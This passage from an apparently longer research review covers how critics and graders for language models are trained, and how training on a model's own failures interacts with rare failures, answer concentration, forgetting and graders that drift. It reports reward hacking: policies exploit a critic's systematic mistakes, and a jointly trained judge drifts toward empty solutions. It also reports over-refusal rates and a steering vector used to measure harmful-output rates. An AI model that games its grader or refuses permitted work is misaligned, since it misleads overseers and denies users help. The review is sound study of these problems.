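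Lightman and colleagues looked for solutions to label that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the verifier, rather than picking solutions at random. They call these convincing wrong-answer solutions. A wrong final answer means at least one step is wrong, and a high score means the verifier has probably accepted that step, so both the model that wrote the solution and the verifier have failed. CriticGPT's contractors applied much the same test when they checked that a critic could miss the bugs they inserted.

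Human labels were too expensive for a controlled test, so Lightman and colleagues used a large verifier to label solutions and trained smaller verifiers on its labels. To select the solutions, they first trained a small verifier on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. Of the solutions they selected, 80 percent were the most convincing wrong ones, judged by those scores, and the rest were the most convincing of those left. From lines fitted to the results, they estimated that training on this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on a random one.

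That gain came from a fixed selector. Retraining the selector as new labels came in should have kept its choices closer to the verifier's current mistakes, but it made the process unstable and the resulting verifiers were no better. The researchers did retrain it between rounds when collecting the human-labelled data, but they could not test whether this helped. One fixed model wrote all the solutions at each scale, so the 2.6 figure measures the benefit of choosing among one model's errors and does not show whose errors are best.

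### Who or what plants the error

Later experiments used a model or a set of rules instead of contractors to plant errors, and the planted errors mostly did worse. In the most direct comparison, *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct learned from critiques it had written itself. In one version, it planted errors in correct mathematics solutions and criticised the results. In the other two, it criticised solutions sampled from seven other models, once unaided and once with a correct solution to consult. The table shows how often the trained critic's correction reached the right answer, and a combined score for finding the first wrong step and accepting correct solutions.

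| Training | Right after correction | Finding the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Planted errors | 49.0 | Unstable |
| Sampled solutions | 55.1 | 38.7 |
| Sampled solutions, with a correct one to consult | 58.3 | 45.1 |

All three versions used the same problems and original solutions, yet training on planted errors made the critic worse at correction than before. Tang, Li and colleagues found that the model's planted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. Wu and colleagues had similar trouble when they prompted models to produce realistic errors for their correction experiments. The models often pointed out the mistake in the text or made an implausible one.

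The choice of model that wrote the sampled solutions made little difference. With 10,000 examples, using solutions from only one of the seven models gave correction scores between 55.9 and 56.5, compared with 56.8 for all seven. The model being trained was not one of the seven, so training on its own errors might still have had a different effect. The trained critic improved by 10.3 points on deliberately incorrect solutions but by only 1.2 points on its own solutions, and most of the 1.2-point gain came from a single set of science questions. But many of its own solutions were already correct, which left less to improve.

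Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, compared natural errors with errors inserted by rules. They trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to detect when an answer misquotes a table or leaves out part of it. All the natural errors came from Qwen3-8B on one collection of questions. The critic's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 69.5 to 78.2, averaged over three models' answers to three collections of questions. The score rose for all nine combinations of model and collection, including those where both were new to the critic.

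A second critic trained on the inserted errors gained most when the model or the questions matched its training data. It got worse on financial tables and on answers from Llama 4 Scout, which doesn't write out long reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest it learned quirks of the insertion rules. But the natural errors had another advantage, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled both them and the test answers. The first critic may therefore also have learned some of that judge's labelling patterns.

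*OS-Oracle* (2025) reports the opposite result for a critic of actions on a computer screen. Each training set had 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 wrong ones, and synthetic wrong actions worked clearly better than actions GPT had labelled as wrong. The reliability of the labels could explain this result, as it could for CriticGPT, because a model can misjudge an action. The planted errors that failed were easy for a model or a rule to produce, whereas CriticGPT's contractors had tried to write errors that would fool a critic. No experiment has compared these two kinds of planted errors under the same conditions.

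### When the graded model changes

Yang and colleagues' critic worked on models it had never seen, but those models had not trained against it. Reinforcement learning with a critic's verdict as the reward is a harder test, because the graded model changes in response to the critic's mistakes. Whether this matters depends on the kind of mistake. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the critic's verdict. If the critic accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $\rho^-$, the average verdict is

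$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

A critic that accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of correct ones gives wrong answers an average reward of 0.1 and correct answers 0.8. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, removes the constant $\rho^+$, the 0.1 rate at which the critic accepts wrong answers. The difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.7, which slows learning but doesn't change its direction.

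This holds only if the critic's mistakes depend on nothing but whether the answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic mistake but not a random one. If the critic always accepts solutions that add 20 percent of the sale price, the 96-dollar answer earns the full reward every time, and training makes it more common. CriticGPT learned to leave out certain types of error, which would be a systematic mistake of this kind, but McAleese and colleagues used it to help people and did not train a policy against it.

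*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) tested a verifier on an artificial sequence task. The verifier had learned from the starting policy's answers, and it was inaccurate on answers from a policy that had since trained against it. A grader that is accurate at the start of training can therefore become inaccurate as the policy changes.

*$V_1$* (2026) trains one model to solve problems and judge solutions at the same time, using the same fresh samples for both, so that the judge always trains on current errors. Joint training also lets the model cheat if the judge is rewarded for pairs in which both solutions are wrong. The model can then drift towards writing empty or obviously wrong solutions, because those are the easiest to judge.

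## Repeated training on current failures

Training a verifier alongside the policy keeps the verifier effective on the policy's current errors. The same reasoning supports repeatedly training the policy on its own latest mistakes, but this has risks. Some failures are too rare to appear in the samples, and the model may narrow its output to very few answers. Old failures may return once they are no longer in the training data, and the grader may misjudge answers unlike those it learned from.

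### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that 1,000 samples contain no such answer is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt an average of once in 10,000 samples. A training round that draws 1,000 samples from that prompt would miss the failure about 90 percent of the time, and ten such rounds would all miss it about 37 percent of the time. If users send the prompt a million times, they will get the dangerous answer about 100 times.

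In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained for safety. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. A judge model graded the answers, so some of this increase may be false alarms. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests.

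Training against sampled failures may also lower the probability of similar failures that were never sampled, but the samples would not show whether this had happened.

People or adversarial programs can search for prompts that make a rare failure common. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If a tester finds a wording that produces the dangerous answer one time in ten, ordinary sampling will find the failure. The failure is still the model's own, because the tester supplies only the prompt and the model produces the answer.

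Another way to search is to alter the model. Angell and colleagues added a vector to the model's internal activations that made harmful answers more likely. They then estimated how often the original model $\pi$ would give such answers from $k$ samples of the altered model $q$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They used the altered model only for measurement. If they trained on its answers, weighting them by $\pi/q$ would make the average push against the failure as weak as with ordinary sampling, but omitting the weight would push hard against a very unlikely answer, which can cause squeezing.

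Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied failures that a small set of test prompts misses. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a failure, then extrapolated from the ten worst prompts to predict the risk among many more. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. Such a forecast can show where to search harder, but it doesn't provide a failure to train on.

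### Concentration on a few answers

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed how a model's own samples can narrow its range of answers. They studied IPO, a relative of DPO. If training finds the exact minimum of the loss, the log probability of each answer changes by

$$\Delta(y) = \kappa \sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\, P(y \succ y') + \text{constant}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that generates the compared answers, $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that the grader prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the update. An answer therefore gains probability according to its average win rate against answers sampled from $\mu$.

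Suppose the model has three answers to the jacket question: a worked solution that reaches 100 dollars, a bare "100 dollars", and the incorrect 96 dollars. The grader prefers the worked solution to the bare answer 70 percent of the time. It prefers the worked solution to 96 dollars 99 percent of the time, and the bare answer to 96 dollars 98 percent of the time. The win rates of the two correct answers differ by 1 point when both are compared with 96 dollars. They differ by 20 points when both are compared with either correct answer, counting a comparison between identical answers as 50 percent. Once the model stops answering 96 dollars, training on its own samples mostly teaches it to favour the worked solution over the bare answer.

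Chen and colleagues proved a more general version of this. When preferences follow a consistent ranking and the win rates meet a further condition, sampling more from the top of the ranking widens the gaps between answers.

Repeated rounds can multiply the effect if the reference model changes too. The table applies their update rule to the example with $\kappa = 2$, starting from equal probabilities. It shows how many times more likely the worked solution eventually becomes than the bare correct answer.

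| Reference model | Compared answers: a fixed, even mix | Compared answers: the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Always the starting model | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Weighted 90 percent towards the current model | 15 | 55 |
| Always the current model | No limit | No limit |

Training on the model's own answers increases concentration, but updating the reference model increases it much more. With a fully updated reference, the model concentrates on one answer even if it never trains on its own samples.

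Chen and colleagues argue that mixing in a fixed, diverse source cannot fundamentally prevent concentration because its influence fades over rounds. This claim is too strong when the starting model keeps some weight in the reference, because its influence then stays constant, though a strong update can outweigh it. The fixed mix also reduces the ratio from 55 to 15 in the example.

If preferences form a cycle, the model may never settle. Suppose graders prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + a$. Let $\alpha$ be the current model's weight in the reference and $\lambda$ the share of compared answers that come from the current model. The policy keeps oscillating if

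$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \kappa^2 \lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\kappa = 2$ and only the model's own answers, this requires preferences stronger than about 88 percent. If half the answers come from a fixed source, no preference is strong enough.

In this study, Chen and colleagues ran simulations based on human ratings, with four answers per prompt, and did not train any language models. They compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, which may have created cycles of preference that a single grader would not produce.

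Concentration is also harmless when one good answer is enough, but not when users want variety, when the grader scores a wrong answer highest, or when a hard problem needs many different attempts. It may come more from rewarding successes than from penalising failures, because in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training on wrong attempts alone did not narrow the range of problems solved.

### Failures that return

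A model can also start failing again on problems it had learned to solve. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, measured this during reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. For each test problem, they subtracted the model's final success rate from its best rate at any saved checkpoint. They averaged these differences to measure how much ability the model gained and then lost.

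To isolate the effect of training order, one experiment fine-tuned two copies of each starting model on the successful attempts from reinforcement learning runs. One copy saw the attempts in their original order and the other in random order. The original order led to greater losses in all six combinations of model and task. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 in random order. Final accuracy was lower with the original order in four of the six combinations.

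The training data was identical, so the order caused the difference. The problems and solutions the model trains on change as the model changes, and it gradually loses some of what it learned earlier. But the data contained only successes, so the experiment does not show whether reviewing old mistakes would help.

Shen and colleagues then added replay to GRPO. At each step, the model also imitated some of its earlier correct solutions, mostly to problems it had recently done badly on. The table shows results for four of the eight settings, in percent and percentage points.

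| Model and task | Training | Right on first attempt | Solved in 64 attempts | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter-arithmetic puzzles | Standard | 31.8 | 31.8 | 0.2 |
| | Replay | 58.6 | 59.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Standard | 34.4 | 68.8 | 17.5 |
| | Replay | 41.3 | 75.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Standard | 19.7 | 42.7 | 7.7 |
| | Replay | 19.9 | 57.8 | 1.7 |
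| Llama-3.2-3B, programming | Standard | 60.5 | 69.8 | 9.1 |
| | Replay | 59.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |

Replay improved results over 64 attempts in all eight settings, but its effect on first attempts ranged from a slight loss to a large gain. Replay also gave the model more examples to imitate at each step, so reduced forgetting may not explain all of the improvement.

A failure that returns during training can become permanent, as the letter-arithmetic puzzles show. Standard training on them mostly stopped improving within 150 steps. Shen and colleagues explain that the model forgot how to solve some problems and then failed every attempt at them, which left GRPO with nothing to learn from. The average loss from forgetting was small, perhaps because the model had rarely solved the problems it forgot.

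Failures can also return between released versions of a model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) documents 15 versions of a chat model for social conversation, built between January 2024 and April 2025. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 17.9 percent in version 4, rose to 22.2 percent in version 5, then fell to 5.8 percent by version 8. Unnecessary refusals in internal tests rose above 30 percent in versions 5 and 6 before settling near 20 percent. The developers changed much else between versions, so the cause of these increases is unclear from the figures.

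Some methods store failures for reuse. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) keeps a queue of examples that the system judged wrongly. The current models try each example again, so training repeats the difficult ones without relying on old answers. An example leaves the queue only if the models pass. *Learning from Failures* (2026) replays both failed and successful attempts, and increases the share of successes when the model starts doing worse on them.

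### Graders that fall behind

Fresh answers are useful only if the grader can judge them. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used human labels from a fixed collection to train a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to grade answers. The small model then graded pairs of answers for DPO training of Qwen2.5-3B, and its more confident judgements had more weight. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored Qwen2.5-3B's answers higher after DPO than before.

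| Pairs and grader | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Collected pairs, small grader | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| The model's own fresh pairs, small grader | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| The model's own fresh pairs, dedicated reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |

With the small grader, fresh pairs did worse than collected ones and made the summaries worse than before training. The gap may be larger than the table shows, because the same models reach 73.3 and 62.7 percent with collected pairs in the paper's main results. The dedicated reward model also had about half a billion parameters, so size does not explain its much better results.

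Afzali and colleagues attribute the poor results to distribution shift, since the grader had learned only from the collection and the policy's new answers differed from it. They support this with a plot of the answers' representations, but they did not measure the grader's accuracy on the new answers. Even in the collection, the grader agreed with human labels on only about 63 percent of conversation pairs, so its accuracy could not drop far before reaching chance.

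*CharacterFlywheel* measures the decline directly. Its developers collected human preferences in batches and retrained the grader after each batch. The table shows how often each successive grader's choices matched human preferences, where 50 percent is chance.

| Grader trained on data up to | September batch, static chats | December batch, static chats | September batch, interactive chats | December batch, interactive chats |
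|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 55.5% | 63.4% | 52.1% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 74.2% | 64.4% | 66.9% |

Three months later, the September grader was barely better than chance on interactive chats. Retraining restored its accuracy on new data without reducing it on old data. The conversations may have changed as well as the model's answers, so changes in the model may not explain the whole decline.

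An inaccurate grader can make a model look better while it gets worse. A grader trained on user conversations rated version 12 better than the previous version in 70.7 percent of comparisons, while one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7 percent. When the developers tested version 12 with users, their measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent.

### The case for a moving target

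Defenders of fresh sampling can reply that it avoids overfitting to a fixed set of mistakes, because the samples change as the model does.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports this reply. Models fine-tuned on answers generated once, before training, forgot severely. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting, and reinforcement learning, which generates them at every step, was the most resistant to forgetting. These results are consistent with the findings of Shen and colleagues, because fresh answers can cause less forgetting than old ones and still cause enough to limit a model's progress.

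Prompts can also become outdated. *CharacterFlywheel* used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts produced 10.6 percent more engagement among active users. Both copies wrote their own answers, so the advantage came from practising on situations that the current model encounters.

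Fresh sampling therefore helps with failures that are common enough to appear in the samples and that the grader can recognise, but not with a one-in-10,000 failure or a mistake that the grader rewards.

### Which remedies help most

Replacing an outdated or unsuitable grader has some of the largest measured effects. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model labelled the answers in place of people. They trained a small grader on those labels, then trained the policy against that grader. The large model then scored the policy's answers to 2,000 new instructions.

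In the first round, policies that moved far from the starting model got negative scores from the large model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model each time kept positive scores even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

Training the grader on labels from all rounds worked best, but this also gave it more data each time. When Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of data constant, training on a sample from all rounds worked only slightly better than training on the latest labels alone. Most of the benefit of using all rounds therefore probably came from having more data.

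Policies that continued from the previous round failed to recover from early overfitting, even with a better grader trained on a sample of labels from all rounds. Their average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice, though it discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds.

When a model fails again on problems it had learned to solve, the evidence favors replaying successes over keeping the policy close to its starting point. In mathematics, Shen and colleagues found that keeping the policy close with a Kullback–Leibler penalty reduced learning as well as forgetting, and did not reliably prevent collapse at high learning rates. Training with replay remained stable at the same rates. The penalty worked better in programming, where the starting model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts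 and had less to learn.

The evidence for mixing sources is less consistent. Zhao and colleagues point out that external answers can expose a model to behaviour it would rarely produce itself. But in the two-round experiments of Sun and colleagues, starting with external pairs gave the best final result for Zephyr but not for Llama-3. The argument that more diverse sampling cures concentration is based mainly on the theory and simulations of Chen and colleagues.

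These experiments also provide little evidence about failures that never appear in the samples. Wolf and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and *CharacterFlywheel* all tested their models on new prompts, but mostly for kinds of failure that also occurred during training. A stricter test would leave one kind of failure out of the training samples and measure after every round whether it becomes more common.
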